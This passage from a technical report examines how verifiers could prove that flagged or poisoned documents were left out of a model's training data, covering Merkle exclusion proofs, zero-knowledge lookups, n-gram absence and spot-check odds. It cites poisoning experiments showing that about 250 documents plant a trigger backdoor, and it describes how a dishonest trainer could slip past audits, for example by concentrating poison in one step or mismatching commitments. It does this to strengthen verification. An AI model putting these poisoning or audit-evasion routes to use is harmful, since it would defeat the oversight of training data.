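The fourth part takes by far the most computation. Su and colleagues prepare for it by publishing the Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset before training, along with the rules for forming batches, so that both sides can work out the batch schedule in advance. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, considers a developer who trains on privately scraped data first and on the trust's data afterward. It suggests testing whether the starting weights look random and then replaying selected steps, as in proof-of-learning. Replaying only some steps can establish the fourth part with some probability but cannot prove it.

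### Proving that a document isn't in the tree

Take a dataset of eight documents whose hashes, shortened to two digits, are in ascending order:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 07 | 19 | 23 | 41 | 58 | 66 | 80 | 94 |

If a poisoned document has the hash 47, the developer can show that it isn't in a sorted tree by giving the verifier the leaves 41 and 58, each with the hashes that connect it to the root. The left and right turns on the path to the root give each leaf's position, so the verifier can see that 41 is at position 3 and 58 is at position 4. A leaf with the hash 47 would have to be between them, and there is no position between 3 and 4.

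For a billion documents, each of the two paths has about 30 hashes of 32 bytes, so one proof is about 2 kilobytes. Proofs for all 250 poisoned documents would total about half a megabyte.

The proof fails if the tree isn't sorted. A dishonest developer could replace the 94 at position 7 with the poisoned document's 47 without changing the leaves at positions 3 and 4. A verifier who has all the hashes can check their order in one pass. If the developer wants to keep them private, it has to prove in zero knowledge that each hash is larger than the one before it.

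With a sparse Merkle tree, the developer can prove that a document is absent by checking a single place. The tree has a place for every possible hash, and a document's hash determines its place. With three-bit hashes there are eight places, and a document with the hash 101 (five in binary) belongs at place 5. To prove that the document is absent, the developer opens place 5 and shows that it is empty. A real tree has 2²⁵⁶ places, but all empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so nobody has to store them. A developer could still hide a document by putting it in the wrong place, so the evidence about training must show that each document used in a step came from the place its hash determines.

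In *CoSMeTIC*, Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues (2026) use sparse trees for clinical research, where patients may want proof that a study left out their records. They note that earlier systems can prove that a record is missing from a database but not that a particular calculation left it out. In their trees, each node also combines the results from the records below it, so the root fixes both the records and the combined result. They demonstrate this on statistical tests and logistic regression. Neural network training also combines results from many records when it averages gradients, but it does this thousands of times with changing weights.

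Another approach is to prove that a record is on a list of deletions. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the trainer commits to this list as well as to the dataset, and a record's path in the tree of deletions serves as proof that it is no longer in the training data. The security definition counts it as a successful attack if the trainer deletes a record and later puts it back.

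Exclusion proofs also leak information about the dataset. Inclusion proofs can avoid this with salts, as *Trust but Verify* (2021) does for travel data. In a sorted tree, the verifier has to calculate for itself where the poisoned document would go, so the hashes used for sorting can't contain a secret salt. Anyone who sees the two neighboring hashes can therefore check whether a guessed document matches either one.

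### Checking against a private list

Sometimes the flagged list is confidential. In the master's thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), Sharma imagines a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank may break data protection law if it hands the records to an auditor to prove its case.

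In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training starts. The trainer publishes a commitment to its own dataset and, after training, a zero-knowledge proof. Without seeing either dataset, the auditor uses these to check that each training step followed from the committed data and to find which training examples are also in the bank's records.

The protocol searches the bank's set for each training example, whereas the sorted-tree method searched the training data for each flagged record. It uses a zero-knowledge set, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian. Each item determines a path through a tree, here 128 levels deep, and the proof shows whether the item is at the end of that path without revealing anything else about the set. If every training example is shown to be absent from the bank's set, none of the bank's records were in the committed training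 data.

Each lookup adds about 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, however large the set is. For a dataset the size of OPEN-1B's, with 332 million documents, one lookup per document would add about 6.6 terabytes and 17 days of computing, although many machines could share the work. Searching the training data for 250 documents takes far less, but the trainer then learns what is on the list.

The proof of training covers only linear and logistic regression. Sharma tested it on credit card data with up to 23 features and batches of up to 256 examples. At the largest size, each step took about three seconds to prove and half a second to check, and its proof was about 80 kilobytes. In tests that mixed the bank's records with other data in different proportions, the protocol identified all of the bank's records and flagged none of the others.

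Those tests assumed that the trainer commits honestly. The trainer makes two sets of commitments to its data table, one by column for the training arithmetic and one by row for the lookups, but the protocol does not ensure that both sets are to the same table. A dishonest company could commit to the stolen records by column and to harmless records by row. The training proof would pass, and every lookup for a stolen record would show it as absent. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

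Even with the gap closed, changing a value in a stolen record would change its lookup key, so the protocol would report the altered record as absent.

### What counts as absent

Any proof based on exact hashes can miss a copy of the source that has been slightly altered. Developers who filter their data therefore often look for shared runs of tokens instead. Under this n-gram definition, a text counts as present if it shares at least one run of n tokens with the dataset. Llama 3's developers used runs of eight tokens to look for test questions in their training data.

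*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tested what such definitions miss. The researchers trained language models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then looked for 50-token passages that a model completed word for word when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-weight model completed 151,598 such passages. For each model, the researchers removed the passages it had completed from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

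When the researchers removed only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new models still completed up to about 40 percent of the passages. When they removed every stretch of text that shared even five tokens in a row with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 percent. They searched the original data for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of all of them, so the models had mostly learned the passages from slightly different copies. Under the strictest filter, the passages that the models could still complete were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

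A short n catches more of these copies, but it makes absence almost impossible to prove. A trainer could put a hash of every five-token window into a sorted tree, much as Training Witnesses records windows for later searches. But a poisoned page of 500 tokens has 496 such windows, and some will be ordinary phrases like "at the end of the", which occur in any large collection of English text. The page would then count as present even if the trainer had never seen it. The verifier would do better to choose distinctive windows, above all those with the trigger phrase. Proving that the trigger occurs nowhere in the data would also rule out unlisted poisoned documents that use the same trigger.

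The researchers also showed that someone can deliberately defeat an n-gram definition. They took texts of about 250 tokens, too recent to have been in the models' original training data, and created up to 2,000 altered copies that shared no run of n tokens with the original. Fine-tuning on these copies taught models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights to complete the original text, in some cases almost immediately, and worked better on larger models. A trainer could declare such copies openly, and a search for the original would still find no match.

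A good paraphrase might teach a model the same thing as its source without sharing any distinctive run of tokens with it. Text generated by another model can also pass on what that model learned. In the watermarking experiments described earlier, fine-tuning a model on another model's watermarked output left detectable traces. If the declared data includes generated text, a verifier therefore has to consider whether the model that wrote it had learned from the flagged source, either directly or through text from other models. Much of the generated text on the web is unlabeled.

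A model can even learn a behavior that its training data never shows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned responses to particular prompts although the training data never contained them. The paper concludes that developers can't rely on filtering alone to rule out backdoors. Likewise, an absence proof can show that the data didn't contain certain documents or phrases, but not that the model learned nothing equivalent from other text.

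### How much poison a spot check would catch

Souly and colleagues measured how many documents an attacker needs to poison a model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They used three random seeds for each combination and trained 72 models in total. The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

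The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. The number needed hardly changed even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Results were similar when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they mixed in 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

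The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other backdoors. The runs from scratch tested only backdoors that produce gibberish, and more complex behavior may take more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

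Now suppose that a trainer slips 250 undeclared poisoned documents into a run, and a verifier rechecks a random 1 percent of the steps exactly. By the formula for random checks, the chance of catching the trainer depends on how many steps contain the poison:

| Steps with poison | Documents in each | Chance of detection when checking 1% of steps | Share of steps to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
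| 250 | 1 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 5 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 25 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 250 | 1% | 95% |

All 250 documents could fit in a single training step of the 124-million-weight model described earlier, and they would make up about 85 percent of the tokens in that step.

Concentrating the poisoned examples this much may make them less effective. Souly and colleagues tried batches in which 10, 25 or 50 percent of the examples were poisoned, and found that denser batches required more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. If so, a trainer who put all the poison into one step might fail to plant the backdoor. But the experiments don't establish a minimum number of steps, so a verifier can't assume that harmful poison will be spread widely enough for spot checks to find it.

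The table also applies only to poison that the trainer hides. Souly and colleagues consider instead an outsider who plants documents on the web for an honest developer to collect. The developer then declares the poison along with everything else. Even rechecking every step would not reveal it, as in ReplayAudit's negative control, because the replay trains on the same poisoned page as the original run. An absence proof would reveal it only if someone had already flagged the page or a distinctive phrase in it.

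### Testing the finished model for absence

When a developer provides no records, a verifier has to look in the model itself for evidence that a source was left out. An ordinary membership test can't provide that evidence, because it can miss data the model was trained on. When Shetty and colleagues ran one on a model trained on five collections of documents, it detected only two.

Their own test, PRISM, compares how the model under suspicion, T, and a clean reference model, R, rank the documents by difficulty. It also uses a third model, R′, which the verifier makes by fine-tuning a copy of R on the documents while also training it to imitate T's predictions. R′ therefore serves as a rough stand-in for T as it would be if it had learned from the documents. The test statistic is

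Δ = ρ(R, T) − ρ(R′, T)

where ρ is the rank correlation between two models' scores. If Δ is clearly positive, T ranks the documents more like the model that never saw them, which is evidence that T didn't see them either. To judge whether Δ is large enough, the verifier recalculates it on 10,000 random resamples of the documents. If fewer than about 5 percent of the results are zero or negative, the verifier concludes that the trainer left the documents out.

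Before it was trained on one set of medical abstracts, a 410-million-weight model had correlations of 0.84 with R and 0.42 with R′. After training, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.59, so Δ fell from 0.42 to −0.26.

Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight collections of 359 to 990 documents each, including scientific papers, emails, court documents and Reddit posts. In all 32 tests of models that hadn't seen a collection, PRISM correctly concluded that it was absent. It never declared a collection absent from the model that had trained on all eight. They also tested that model with documents it hadn't seen from the same eight sources. PRISM correctly concluded that seven of these sets were absent and was inconclusive on the other.

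Eight correct results are too few to establish a low error rate. A test that wrongly cleared trainers 30 percent of the time would still have a 6 percent chance of making no such mistake in eight tries. In five of the eight cases, Δ was slightly positive for the model that had seen the documents, so that model's rankings were closer to R's. The test avoided false conclusions only because the differences were too small to be statistically significant. For the scientific papers, a difference of the same size would have been significant with roughly twice as many documents.

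PRISM can also wrongly declare documents absent if the reference model is too small. It did so in six of eight tests when Shetty and colleagues used reference models with 70 million and 160 million weights, but made no such mistakes with the one that had 1 billion. They recommend a reference model with enough capacity. Some values of two settings used in making R′ can also produce false conclusions of absence. A trainer who could choose the reference model or the settings might be able to get the result they wanted.

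PRISM's results stayed stable down to about 150 documents, so a list of 250 poisoned documents is long enough in principle. But Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on ordinary text, and the random gibberish in poisoned documents may not have the shared order of difficulty that the method relies on. PRISM also assumes that the trainer used either the whole collection or none of it, so the result would be unreliable if the trainer used only some of the documents.

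PRISM also requires token probabilities that haven't been manipulated, and Shetty and colleagues didn't test it against a trainer who tries to manipulate them. If the probabilities come through the developer's service, the developer could alter them or supply those of a different model. Publishing the weights would prevent that, but a trainer could still adjust the weights before release so that the model ranks the flagged documents as a clean model would. Nobody has measured how difficult that would be.
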